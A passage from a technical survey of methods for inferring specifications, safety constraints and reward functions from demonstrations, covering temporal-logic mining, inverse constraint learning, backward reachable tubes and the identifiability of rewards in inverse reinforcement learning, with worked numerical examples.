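Mining tools usually return the smallest formula that separates good runs from bad ones. For FrozenLake this was often just "eventually reach the goal", because players who fell into a hole never got there. The formula classifies the runs correctly, but a player built to satisfy it has no reason to avoid holes. Kouteili and colleagues therefore had their tool search for two formulas, one about what must eventually happen and one about what must always hold.

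The initial data contained two successful runs and two that ended in a hole. The tool found the right goal, but its safety rule was "never move up". Both failed runs had included a move up and neither successful run had, so the rule fitted the data perfectly. An agent built to follow it went straight down and fell into a hole. With this run added, the tool produced a more sensible rule, to avoid the first two holes. The next agent avoided both and fell into the third, which no earlier run had visited. The tool found the rule that covered all three holes only after this failure.

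The final rule compares the player's position with the positions of the holes, so it also works on boards with a different layout. Agents built from rules mined from 12 successful and 12 failed runs on a single board won all 50 test games on new boards. Three methods that imitate successful players each won at most 42, even when trained on 1,000 runs on varied boards. The language used to express the rules was essential to this result. When Kouteili and colleagues encoded the coordinates as binary digits and mined rules in ordinary temporal logic, they got formulas such as "eventually, bit 1 of x is true", which fit the data but had no useful meaning.

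More data of the same kind may not help either. In another game, the player has to walk around a cliff at the bottom edge of the board. From runs on one board, where the cliff was one row high, the tool inferred a rule that amounts to staying off the bottom row except at the start and the goal. On that board, this is the same as staying off the cliff, so no number of runs there could separate the two rules. On test boards with cliffs up to three rows high, the resulting agent won 17 of 50 games, whether the tool had learned from the smallest training set or one five times as large. When the training boards varied, the smallest set was enough to win all 50.

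### Learning from correct runs only

Researchers can safely collect examples of a game character falling into a hole, but not of a self-driving car hitting pedestrians. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) therefore studies what a program can learn from correct examples alone.

As with the delivery robot's speed limits, correct examples can never rule out the most permissive candidate, which here is "anything is allowed". That is also the simplest rule, so preferring simple rules makes the problem worse. Preferring strict rules causes the opposite problem, because the strictest rule that fits allows only the runs in the data. Gold's theorem, which the first specification miners had already run into, rules out a perfect solution. Roy and colleagues use a compromise that Florent Avellaneda and Alexandre Petrenko proposed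 in 2018. They limit the size of the rule, then look for the strictest rule within that limit.

Suppose a machine beeped 2, 4 and 6 times on three correct runs, and we want an automaton that accepts the correct numbers of beeps. The strictest automaton that fits these runs depends on how many states we allow. With one state, it accepts every number. With three states (no beeps yet, an odd number so far, an even number so far), it accepts all positive even numbers. With eight, it accepts only 2, 4 and 6. The data are the same each time, so whoever sets the limit on states chooses between these rules, probably without knowing it.

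There may also be more than one strictest rule. With five states, one candidate accepts the positive even numbers, and another accepts the numbers that leave a remainder of 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 5. Both accept 2, 4 and 6. The second accepts 1 and rejects 8, so neither rule is stricter than the other.

Roy and colleagues' algorithm for automata starts with the automaton that accepts every trace. It then uses a general-purpose logic solver to find another automaton within the size limit that accepts all the examples but strictly fewer traces overall, and repeats this until the solver proves that none exists. They also give algorithms for temporal logic formulas. The algorithms guarantee that no rule within the limit that fits the examples is stricter than the result. The result may still be unsound as a specification, because it may reject correct behaviour that hasn't occurred yet.

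### Comparing demonstrators with random behaviour

A demonstration contains more information than an accepted trace, because the demonstrator was trying to do something. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) use this to rank candidate rules without labels. They compare how often the demonstrations satisfy a rule with how often an agent taking random actions would. If the demonstrators nearly always satisfy a rule that is hard to satisfy by accident, they were probably following it.

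To turn this into a formula, they use the principle of maximum entropy, which is to assume as little as possible beyond what the evidence requires. Let n be the number of demonstrations, p the share of them that satisfy the rule, and q the probability that random actions would satisfy it. If p is at least q, the rule's score is

n × [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ]

and otherwise they rule it out. The probability of a rule is roughly proportional to e raised to the power of its score.

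With five demonstrations, the rule "anything is allowed" has p = 1 and q = 1, so it scores 0, and the method avoids the trivial answer that causes so much trouble when learning from correct runs. A rule that all five demonstrations satisfy, and that random actions satisfy 1% of the time, scores 5 × ln 100, or about 23. If one of the five demonstrations breaks that rule, its score falls to about 16. That is still far above 3.5, the score of a rule that all five satisfy but that random actions satisfy half the time. The method can therefore tolerate mistakes by the demonstrator, whereas Roy and Huang's learner would discard a rule after one contrary label.

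The score has the same weakness as the search for the strictest rule. Among rules that fit the same demonstrations, it always favours the one that is hardest to satisfy by accident, and "do exactly what was done in these five runs" is very hard to satisfy that way. The choice of candidate rules again prevents this answer.

In one experiment, a robot on a grid already had rules to reach a charging tile and avoid lava. It lacked the rule that after stepping in water it had to dry off on a special tile before recharging. A human operator gave five demonstrations, and the algorithm chose from 930 candidate rules, including odd ones like "be wet before entering lava". In about 95 seconds it picked out the rule against recharging while wet, which the robot could simply add to the two it already had.

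Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues contrast this with learning a reward function from the same demonstrations. Their reward function for charging and avoiding lava worked on the original grid, but when they removed one of the charging tiles, the route with the highest total reward went through the lava. A rule to avoid lava would have forbidden such a route on any grid.

The 2017 model assumed that demonstrators have more control than they do. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) gives the example of an agent that tries to reach a charging tile while avoiding lava, in a world where it sometimes slips. The agent slips and fails, but a person who watches it try to correct course can still guess what it was trying to do. The 2017 model gave the real task a lower likelihood than "anything is allowed" because it effectively assumed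 that the agent could foresee its slips. The 2019 model assumes that the agent can only react to what has happened so far, and it made the real task more than three times as likely as each alternative considered.

They also tested six demonstrations of the full task, in one of which the agent kept slipping and ran out of time before it could dry off. The scores below are natural logarithms of how much more likely the demonstrations are under each rule than under "anything is allowed":

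| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Anything is allowed | 0 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge eventually | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The full task explains the demonstrations best by a wide margin, even though one demonstration failed it. The difference of 12 between it and the runner-up means the demonstrations are about 160,000 times as likely under the full task. "Avoid lava" scores very poorly on its own but is still part of the best answer. An agent whose only goal was to avoid lava would presumably have had little reason to head for the charger. A method that looked for the three requirements one at a time and kept only those that scored well alone would have missed two of them.

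However, the eight rules in the table were chosen by hand. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia leave open how a program should choose which rules to score and what probability to assign each rule before using any demonstrations. They regard good prior probabilities as essential to avoid overfitting.

All of these methods also need a list of events to record, just as the delivery robot needed someone to record the weather. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) try to do without such a list. They infer a reward machine, an automaton that tracks the stage a task has reached and gives rewards accordingly. Suppose a robot at a junction turns left if it has been to the coffee machine and right if it hasn't. The robot behaves differently at the same place, so the task must have been at a different stage each time. The learner can then infer that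 the visit to the coffee machine made the difference, without being told in advance that coffee matters.

Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of up to S × u² steps are enough for such a learner, where S is the number of states in the world and u is the maximum number of stages in the machine. For 25 squares and three stages, that is 225 steps. The proof assumes that the learner knows exactly how likely the agent is to take each action after each history, and that the agent is optimal in a precise sense. Even then, the learner may recover a different machine from the one the agent's designer intended, though it would lead to the same behaviour in that world.

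### Safety rules supplied in advance

If the demonstrators' reward is known, a learner can sometimes infer from their detours which constraints they were obeying. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) instead have someone write down the safety rule before learning starts. The rule replaces a potentially infinite set of negative examples, so no one has to produce unsafe runs, such as robot crashes, to collect them. It also excludes from the start a specification that allows every behaviour.

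The method learns an automaton by merging states. It starts with a tree that has one branch for each distinct demonstration and accepts only those demonstrations. It then merges states that seem to lead to similar futures, which makes the automaton smaller and more general. If it merges too many states, the automaton loses distinctions that matter. For example, after merging a state where the robot is wet with one where it is dry, the automaton will wrongly accept runs where the robot recharges while wet.

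Watanabe and colleagues ran an ordinary merging algorithm on the five demonstrations from the lava and water grid. With a cautious setting, it learned that the robot has to dry off before it recharges, but with an aggressive setting it learned only that the robot has to reach the charger. Nobody knows a general way to choose the right setting.

To prevent such merges, they also turn the safety rule into an automaton and tag each state of the tree with the safety automaton's state at that point. The learner may merge two states only if their tags match. They prove that if no demonstration violates the safety rule, the final automaton accepts no trace that violates it, for any setting and any number of demonstrations. With the aggressive setting and the same five demonstrations, the learner now returned a small automaton that required the robot both to reach the charger and to stay safe.

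A simpler alternative is to learn first and remove the unsafe traces afterwards. This gives the same guarantee, but in this case it produced a larger automaton, with 13 states. It also distorted the probabilities that represent the demonstrators' preferences, such as which of two places they like to visit first.

The guarantee covers only what the safety rule covers. In the five demonstrations, the robot always went straight from the drying tile to the charger, and the ordinary algorithm with the cautious setting learned a rule requiring the robot to get there in one step. Watanabe and colleagues point out that this rule would be correct if the demonstrator intended it, and that otherwise more demonstrations could remove it. The safety rule prohibits lava and recharging while wet, so it doesn't determine whether the robot must reach the charger in one step.

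## Which constraints can be inferred from safe demonstrations?

Inverse constraint learning infers a constraint from demonstrations that obey it. The learner knows what reward the demonstrators were seeking and looks for places where they accepted less of it than they could have had. For example, if people in a hurry keep walking around a lawn instead of across it, the lawn is probably off limits. This doesn't require anyone to break the rule, or to write it down first as in Watanabe and colleagues' method.

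### What a detour shows

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) prove a precise version of this inference in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. Suppose an expert's run earns the most reward of any run that the constraint permits. If a different run from the same starting point would have earned more, it must break the constraint at some step, because otherwise the expert's run would not be the best one permitted.

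*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) narrows down which part of an avoided route is unsafe by dividing the space into cells, each either safe or unsafe. Every cell on a demonstrated route is safe, and every route the demonstrator could have taken that would have served the demonstrator's objective better contains at least one unsafe cell. Suppose a robot makes a detour around three cells, A, B and C. At least one of them is unsafe, which leaves seven possibilities. If the robot crosses A and C in other demonstrations, B must be unsafe.

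If the demonstration crosses only A, then B, C or both could be unsafe. A cautious learner marks only the cells that are unsafe in every remaining possibility, so here it marks none. Chou and colleagues show that their method can return a set of cells that are all guaranteed to be unsafe. Such a set is a sound specification because it forbids nothing safe, but it may miss many unsafe cells.

The inference also depends on knowing the demonstrators' reward. If the walkers go round the lawn because they like the flowers along the path, a learner whose reward function counts only travel time will wrongly infer that walking on the grass is forbidden.

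### The most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank possible constraints by how well they explain the demonstrations. They assume that people usually choose well but not always, so that the probability of a run ξ grows exponentially with its total reward R(ξ). A constraint C makes some runs impossible, and the others become more likely:

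P(ξ | C) = e^R(ξ) / Z(C), for every run ξ that C permits

Here Z(C) is the sum of e^R(ξ) over all permitted runs. The rewards of the demonstrations are fixed, so a constraint can make them more likely only by reducing Z(C). The best constraint therefore forbids the runs that would otherwise be most probable, without forbidding any demonstration.

Suppose that, without any constraint, 70% of people would cross the park over the lawn, 28% would take the path and 2% would go round the lake. We watch five people, and all take the path.

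| Constraint | Probability that all five take the path |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17% |
| No walking round the lake | 0.19% |
| No walking on the lawn | 71% |
| Neither lawn nor lake | 100% |

A ban on the lawn explains the data far better than a ban on the lake route, but banning both does better still. Scobee and Sastry point out that if any set of states and actions could be off limits, the most likely answer is always to forbid everything the demonstrators didn't do. To avoid this, they add one simple constraint at a time, beginning with the one that removes the most probability. They stop when the next one would raise the average log-probability of a demonstration by less than a threshold, which they set to 0.1. In the park, banning the lawn raises it by 1.2, and then banning the lake route would add only 0.07, so the lake route stays open. Scobee and Sastry also prove that choosing constraints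 this way removes at least 63% as much probability as the best possible set of the same size.

The lake route might really be banned, but the method can't find a constraint that hardly affects the demonstrators. In a test on a grid of 81 squares, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right and demonstrators would rarely have made that move anyway.

Scobee and Sastry also applied the method to recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They had first learned the walkers' reward from walks through the same space when it was empty. The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also wrongly marked three other squares as forbidden.

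The method can't learn a constraint that even one demonstration breaks. It also treats the outcome of each action as certain. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extended it to uncertain outcomes and estimated the demonstrators' tolerance for risk at the same time. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaced the list of forbidden states with a neural network.

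### A game between two players

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, treat the problem as a game. One player chooses a policy, and the other chooses a constraint that the expert obeys and the policy breaks. The constraint is a function c that gives a cost to each step. Let J(π, f) be the expected total of a function f over a run of policy π, let r be the known reward, and let π_E be the expert's policy. The method alternates between two steps:

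- *Inner step:* find the policy π that maximises J(π, r), subject to J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c). This is the most rewarding policy that costs no more than the expert's.
- *Outer step:* find the c in the candidate class that maximises J(π, c) − J(π_E, c), averaged over the policies found so far. This is the constraint that best separates them from the expert.

In the park, the first policy has no constraints, so it crosses the lawn. The outer step then puts a cost on grass, because the policy walks on it and the expert doesn't. If the next policy cuts through a flower bed instead, the outer step adds a cost there too.

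Kim and colleagues prove that at least one of the resulting constraints leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert. This policy may violate the real constraint slightly more than the expert does, but with enough rounds the excess shrinks to zero. The proof assumes the candidate class contains the real constraint. The expert doesn't have to be optimal. When the researchers added random noise to the expert's actions, the method didn't recover the exact constraint, but its policy earned more than the expert and was just as safe.

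The guarantee covers behaviour on the demonstrated task, not the constraint itself. Two constraints that differ only in places the expert never goes fit the demonstrations equally well, so the learner has no good way to choose between them, even though the difference may matter on a new task.

### Failure and inevitable failure

A learned constraint may not describe what the expert was trying to avoid. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that exact inference returns the backward reachable tube rather than the failure set. The failure set contains the states in which something has already gone wrong, such as a car hitting a wall. The tube contains those states and every other state from which failure is inevitable.

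Take a car heading straight for a wall, and let its state be its distance from the wall and its speed. A car that travels at speed v and can brake at b metres per second squared needs v²/(2b) metres to stop:

| Speed | Braking at 5 m/s² | Braking at 10 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 5 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 20 m |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 45 m |

At 20 m/s and 30 m from the wall, the car with weaker brakes hasn't hit the wall but can no longer avoid it, so this state is in the tube but not in the failure set. The car with stronger brakes can still avoid the wall, so for that car the same state is in neither set.

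Qadri and colleagues first show that an expert who avoids the failure set behaves exactly like one who avoids the tube. The proof is short:

1. Every failure is in the tube, so a policy that never enters the tube never fails.
2. Once a policy enters the tube, it will fail whatever it does next. A policy that never fails therefore never enters the tube.
3. The two constraints therefore permit exactly the same policies, so for any reward, the same policies are best.

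No number of safe demonstrations can therefore distinguish "don't hit the wall" from "always leave enough room to stop", just as no label could separate the two taxi rules that agreed on every possible run. The proof assumes that runs last long enough for the inevitable failure to happen, and that either nothing disturbs the car or a safe policy has to withstand the worst possible disturbance. If the disturbances were random, an expert could enter the tube and get out again by luck.

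The lemma shows that the two sets are indistinguishable, but it doesn't explain why a learner would return the larger one. To explain this, Qadri and colleagues analyse an idealised version of the two-player game in which any set of states could be off limits. The learner's first policy has no constraint and acts somewhat randomly, so it visits every state with some probability. The expert also acts somewhat randomly, and visits every state outside the tube but none inside it. The outer step compares how often the two visit each state. The ratio of the learner's visits to the expert's is infinite inside the tube and finite outside it, so a single round is enough to identify the tube.

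This result depends on the expert eventually visiting every safe state. If the expert never visited some safe state, the ratio would be infinite there too, and the learner would forbid that state.

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that had to get past a round obstacle while disturbances pushed it. One version of the car was agile, and the other had less than half as much control over its speed and steering. They ran Kim and colleagues' method on about 200 demonstrations with varied starting points and goals. To check the results, they computed the real tubes with a standard solver, given the obstacle's location.

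For both cars, the learned constraint closely resembled the tube. The agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle, while the other car's was clearly larger. Earlier experiments had often used agile systems, which may be why researchers thought they were recovering the failure set. The remaining errors were at least partly due to sparse demonstrations in some places. The test used only one simple system, whose state was its position and heading.

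### Moving a constraint to another car

The learned boundary depends on the car as much as on the wall. Suppose a learner infers the boundary from a car that brakes at 10 m/s², and an engineer uses it in a warning system for a car that brakes at 5 m/s². At 20 m/s and 30 m from the wall, the system gives no warning, because the first car could stop in 20 m, but the second needs 40 m. If the second car's driver brakes as hard as possible for the full 30 m, the square of its speed falls from 400 to 400 − 2 × 5 × 30 = 100, so it hits the wall at 10 m/s.

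Transferring the constraint in the other direction is safe but more restrictive than necessary. A car with strong brakes would stay 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s, although 20 m would be enough, and some tasks might become impossible.

The car with weak brakes would also be safe if it used a model of its own brakes to plan routes that never cross the old boundary. At 20 m/s and 30 m from the wall, it would cross the boundary 10 m from the wall even with full braking. It would predict this and slow down earlier. Planning this way doesn't make the weaker car too cautious in this example, although Qadri and colleagues argue that it can have that effect on a weaker system. A car with strong brakes can do anything that a car with weak brakes can, so a route that is safe for the weaker car never enters the stronger car's tube.

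To recover the wall itself, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several systems and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. With these two cars, the result is the boundary learned from the car with stronger brakes, and a boundary closer to the wall would require a car with even better brakes. They also suggest using features that don't depend on how the system moves. For example, if the candidate constraints used only the car's position, one demonstration of parking right next to the wall would show that being close to it is allowed.

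The cautious approach of Chou and colleagues also avoids the problem. The failure set alone is always one possible explanation, so any state that every explanation forbids must be a real failure. They report that their method generalises to systems with different dynamics. However, it may leave many real dangers unmarked.

If the system stays the same, the tube is more useful than the failure set, because a warning is no help once a crash is inevitable. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses learned constraints to build safety filters, which change a controller's actions only when those actions would lead out of the safe states. It uses the learned constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, then trains the filter on these labels. In three simple simulated tasks, the collision rates were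 0%, 0.2% and 1.8%. For a simulated quadrotor drone, the rate was 17.1%, compared with 1.5% for a filter trained on the true labels. It fell to 9.3% without a shortcut that had sped up training.

### What helps, and what it costs

Demonstrations of several tasks leave fewer places where the learner can infer constraints that don't exist. Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, using ten tasks with different routes. From one task, the learner inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. From all ten together, it recovered approximately the right maze. Learning a separate constraint from each task and averaging them did not work.

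Recovering a constraint exactly takes far more evidence. Kim and colleagues' proof requires as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, and the constraint must prevent each expert from earning a higher reward. For a grid of 25 squares with four actions, that is 100 experts. With fewer tasks, they prove a PAC guarantee that, with high probability, the learner is nearly as safe as the experts and earns nearly as much reward, on average over new tasks. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many tasks. The guarantee assumes that the new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones and that all tasks share the same constraint and dynamics. Because it covers only average performance, the learner could still be dangerous on a rare task.

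A learner can also choose which demonstrations to ask for. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) use a statistical model to estimate where the constraint boundary is and how uncertain each part of it is. The learner picks a starting point and a goal so that the shortest safe route between them will probably touch an uncertain part. The points where the demonstrator's route touches the boundary show where the boundary is and which way it faces.

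In a quadcopter simulation, the learner correctly classified 99.2% of 27,000 test points, compared with 94.2% when it chose starting points and goals at random. The method requires known dynamics, a known cost function for the demonstrator, and demonstrations that no small change could improve. The demonstrator must also be able to start wherever the learner chooses. In the experiments, a starting point needed only a 30% or 55% probability of being safe under the model, depending on the type of query, so a human demonstrator would need to be able to refuse.

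Zhang and colleagues address the case where the learner doesn't know the dynamics and can't safely experiment. Their method first uses the demonstrations to learn how the system moves. It then makes small random changes to the expert's actions and predicts the results instead of carrying the actions out. It treats the predicted runs that earn more reward than the expert's as examples of unsafe behaviour.

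In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and the real unsafe regions averaged 0.707 on a scale from 0 to 1. The main earlier method scored 0.425, even though it also had data that could include violations. On five simulated robots, the new method led to 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations, though three of the robots also earned less reward.

The supporting proof, about detours, assumes that the expert is optimal and that the learner knows the reward, the dynamics and the value of every later state exactly. In practice, the method estimates the dynamics and the values, and it bases the value estimates on the expert's own runs, which never include a state where a crash is inevitable. It may therefore wrongly rate a run that ends 30 m from the wall with weak brakes as better than the expert's, and mark states in the tube as violations.

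All of these methods assume that the learner knows the reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and allows demonstrators to have different preferences. In its grid world, some demonstrators prefer walking on grass and others on rocks, but water is off limits to all. The learner isn't told which demonstrator has which preference. It repeatedly sorts the demonstrations into groups, estimates what each group prefers, and looks for squares that, if forbidden, would make the demonstrations as a whole more likely.

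On a grid of 25 squares, the constraint learned by Shah and colleagues' method had a mean squared error of 0.027, equivalent to less than one wrong square. The error was 0.25 for McPherson and colleagues' method and 0.36 for *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Most of this improvement didn't come from recognising different preferences. When the learner treated everyone as a single group, its error was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 for two groups in the same test.

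The method assumes that the number of groups is known in advance and that nobody breaks the constraint. It also wrongly forbade some squares that no demonstrator had visited. Because the learner must now also infer the reward, a square that everyone avoids could be either forbidden or just unpopular. Which one the method infers depends on a threshold that the researchers set by hand.

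## How far does behaviour determine the goal behind it?

Most methods for learning constraints take the demonstrators' reward as given. Inverse reinforcement learning, a problem Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, infers the reward function itself from their behaviour. A robot trained to copy its demonstrators would repeat their mistakes and might fail in places they never visited. A robot that pursued their actual goal could do better on both counts. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions self-driving vehicles that use reward functions inferred from expert drivers in unfamiliar surroundings.

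Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Some differences between them never matter, and others matter only when circumstances change. If we know nothing about how rational the demonstrators are, their behaviour doesn't narrow down the reward function at all.

### Three models of how people choose

To get from behaviour to a reward function, a learner needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people act given what they want. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the three most common ones:

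- *Optimal:* the demonstrator always takes an action that leads to the highest expected total reward.
- *Boltzmann-rational:* the demonstrator usually chooses well, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The probability of taking action a in state s is proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)). Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and a higher β means fewer mistakes.
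- *Maximum causal entropy:* the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, which favours plans that still work if something goes slightly wrong. Such a person might take a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with several changes.

Mistakes are useful evidence of what someone prefers. Suppose coffee is worth 2 to someone, tea 1 and vinegar −3. An optimal chooser takes coffee every time, so we never find out that they prefer tea to vinegar. A Boltzmann-rational chooser with β = 1 takes coffee 72.7% of the time, tea 26.8% and vinegar 0.5%, and these frequencies reveal the whole ranking.

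### Differences that do not matter

Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, and so does adding the same number to the reward at every step, as long as all runs have the same length. A Boltzmann-rational person would make fewer mistakes if their rewards doubled, but also if β doubled. If β is unknown, a learner can't distinguish these two changes, but it doesn't need to in order to choose a policy.

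Potential shaping is less obvious. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described it in 1999. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a robot is in either a shed or a garden, and at each step it can stay or move. Its owner wants it in the garden, so it gets a reward of 1 for each step it stays there and 0 for anything else. The discount factor γ is 0.5, the shed has a potential of 0, and the garden has a potential of 4.

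| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the shed | 0 | 0 |
| Move to the garden | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 2 |
| Stay in the garden | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 4 − 4 = −1 |
| Move to the shed | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 4 = −4 |

The best policy under the shaped rewards is still to go to the garden and stay, even though they seem to punish the robot for being there. Starting from the shed, moving to the garden and staying there earns 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ... = 1 under the original rewards and 2 − (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ...) = 1 under the shaped ones, while never leaving the shed earns 0 under both. Starting from the garden, staying there earns 2 under the original rewards and −2 under the shaped ones, while leaving for good earns 0 and −4 respectively, so staying is better by 2 in both cases.

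This works for any potential. Over a whole run, shaping adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) at the first step, γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) at the second, and so on. Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run started, so the robot's actions can't change it.

A learner can also move reward between the possible outcomes of a single action. If an action leads to one of two places with equal probability, rewards of 10 and 0 add the same amount to the expected total as 5 and 5. Skalse and Abate call this S′-redistribution.

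They prove that for Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy demonstrators, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping and redistribution, neither of which changes the ranking of policies. With unlimited data and a correct behavioural model, the learner can therefore rank every policy correctly in the environment where it watched the demonstrator. If the demonstrator is optimal, the learner can find out which policies are best but usually not how the others compare, as with the tea and the vinegar. Even that requires the demonstrator to take each optimal action at least some of the time, because the learner can't tell that two options are equally good if the demonstrator always breaks the tie the same way.

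*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the reward functions that fit a given maximum-entropy policy. We can choose any value for each state at each step before the end, and exactly one reward function then fits both the policy and those values. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a convention from econometrics and another from machine learning for picking one of these functions. Using a convention gives a unique answer but no evidence that it is the demonstrator's own reward function.

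### When the environment changes

Potential shaping is harmless only if the learner and the demonstrator use the same discount factor. Suppose the learner recovered the shaped rewards in the table, and an engineer then uses them with a discount factor of 0.9 to make the robot plan further ahead. Moving from the shed to the garden and staying there now earns 2 − (0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 2 − 9 = −7, while staying in the shed earns 0. A robot that starts in the garden loses 10 by staying there and 4 by moving to the shed and staying there. The robot will therefore end up in the shed wherever it starts, although the original rewards favour the garden at either discount factor.

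If the garden's potential is 200 instead of 4, raising the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.51 sends the robot to the shed.

Redistribution causes the same trouble when actions have different effects. Skalse and Abate's example is a robot on a grid with a slippery floor. When it tries to go right, it moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work in the same way. These two reward functions fit their description:

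| Where the robot ends up | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns 1 on average under both reward functions, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left earns −1 under both, and trying to go up or down earns 0, so no behaviour on this floor can distinguish the two functions. On a dry floor, where the robot moves exactly as intended, it goes right under the first function and left under the second.

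Skalse and Abate measure how far apart two reward functions are on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. They prove that, whatever behaviour the learner observed, reward functions that fit it can be a distance of 1 apart in a new environment. This holds after any change in the effects of actions, however small, and after any change in the discount factor in an environment where actions make a difference. The ambiguity is therefore most serious in new environments, where an inferred reward function would be most useful.

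These are worst cases, and they assume that the learner considers every possible reward function. If it considers only functions that reward a single kind of step, for example, no two of them differ by potential shaping. This restriction helps only if the demonstrator's real reward function is also that simple.

The other remedy is to watch the demonstrator in more than one environment. Someone who goes right on both the slippery and the dry floor can't be pursuing the second reward function in the table. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that a learned reward function will transfer, even if it isn't fully identified, when the effects of actions vary enough between the training environments (specifically, if their transition matrices are linearly independent). Variety also matters when several agents interact. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*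 (2026) shows that a learner that sees only one fixed pair of players' policies may be unable to recover even a reward function that predicts a player's best responses.

### How many demonstrations it takes

Real learners have limited data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a driver, these might be speed, comfort and distance from other cars. The learner fits the weights as if the demonstrator were maximising reward plus a bonus for randomness. With n demonstrations, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so halving the error takes about four times as many demonstrations. If each action's outcome is certain and the demonstrator behaves as the model assumes, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Unlike earlier guarantees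 for recovering the weights, this one does not require the demonstrations to cover every state.

The more a feature affects the demonstrator's behaviour, the more it counts in the error measure. A learner that observes drivers only in summer may therefore satisfy the guarantee while poorly estimating how much they dislike ice. If no behaviour distinguishes two sets of weights, the guarantee does not extend to telling them apart. If the demonstrator doesn't fit the model, a modified guarantee still holds, but the learned weights converge on those that best fit the behaviour, which may not be the demonstrator's own.

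A learner can also estimate the whole set of reward functions that fit the behaviour. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) traces research on how much data this takes, from a first analysis by Metelli and colleagues to an algorithm whose data requirements match the theoretical minimum. More data makes the estimate more precise, but it cannot distinguish between reward functions that produce the same behaviour.

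### When the behavioural model is wrong

No simple formula describes how people choose, so every behavioural model is wrong to some extent. Skalse and Abate work out how wrong a model can be before the learner draws false conclusions, and that limit depends on what the learner needs to know.

A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will correctly identify the best policies for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If it needs the full ranking of policies, its model of the demonstrator can be wrong only in the value of the rationality parameter β. A maximum-entropy learner that needs the full ranking can likewise have only the weight on the bonus for randomness wrong. The optimality model is not robust to any error about the demonstrator.

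The condition that people choose the best actions most often is weaker than perfect rationality, but people still break it. A learner would infer the wrong goal from someone who intends to save money but spends it most weekends.

People also discount the future differently from the three standard models, which all assume that each further step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same factor. Psychologists and economists have found that a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, describes people's discounting better. Assuming the wrong discount factor can make a learner overestimate a reward. Suppose someone gives up a reward of 6 now for a different one three steps later. If their discount factor is 0.9, the later reward must be worth at least 6/0.9³, or about 8.2, to them. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.5 will infer a value of at least 48.

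Skalse and Abate prove that a small error in the discount factor, or about the effects of actions, can cause a large error in the reward function. This is because, as described above, two nearly opposite reward functions can fit the same data. Whichever reward function the learner returns, it will be about 0.5 or more away from one of them on the scale from 0 to 1.

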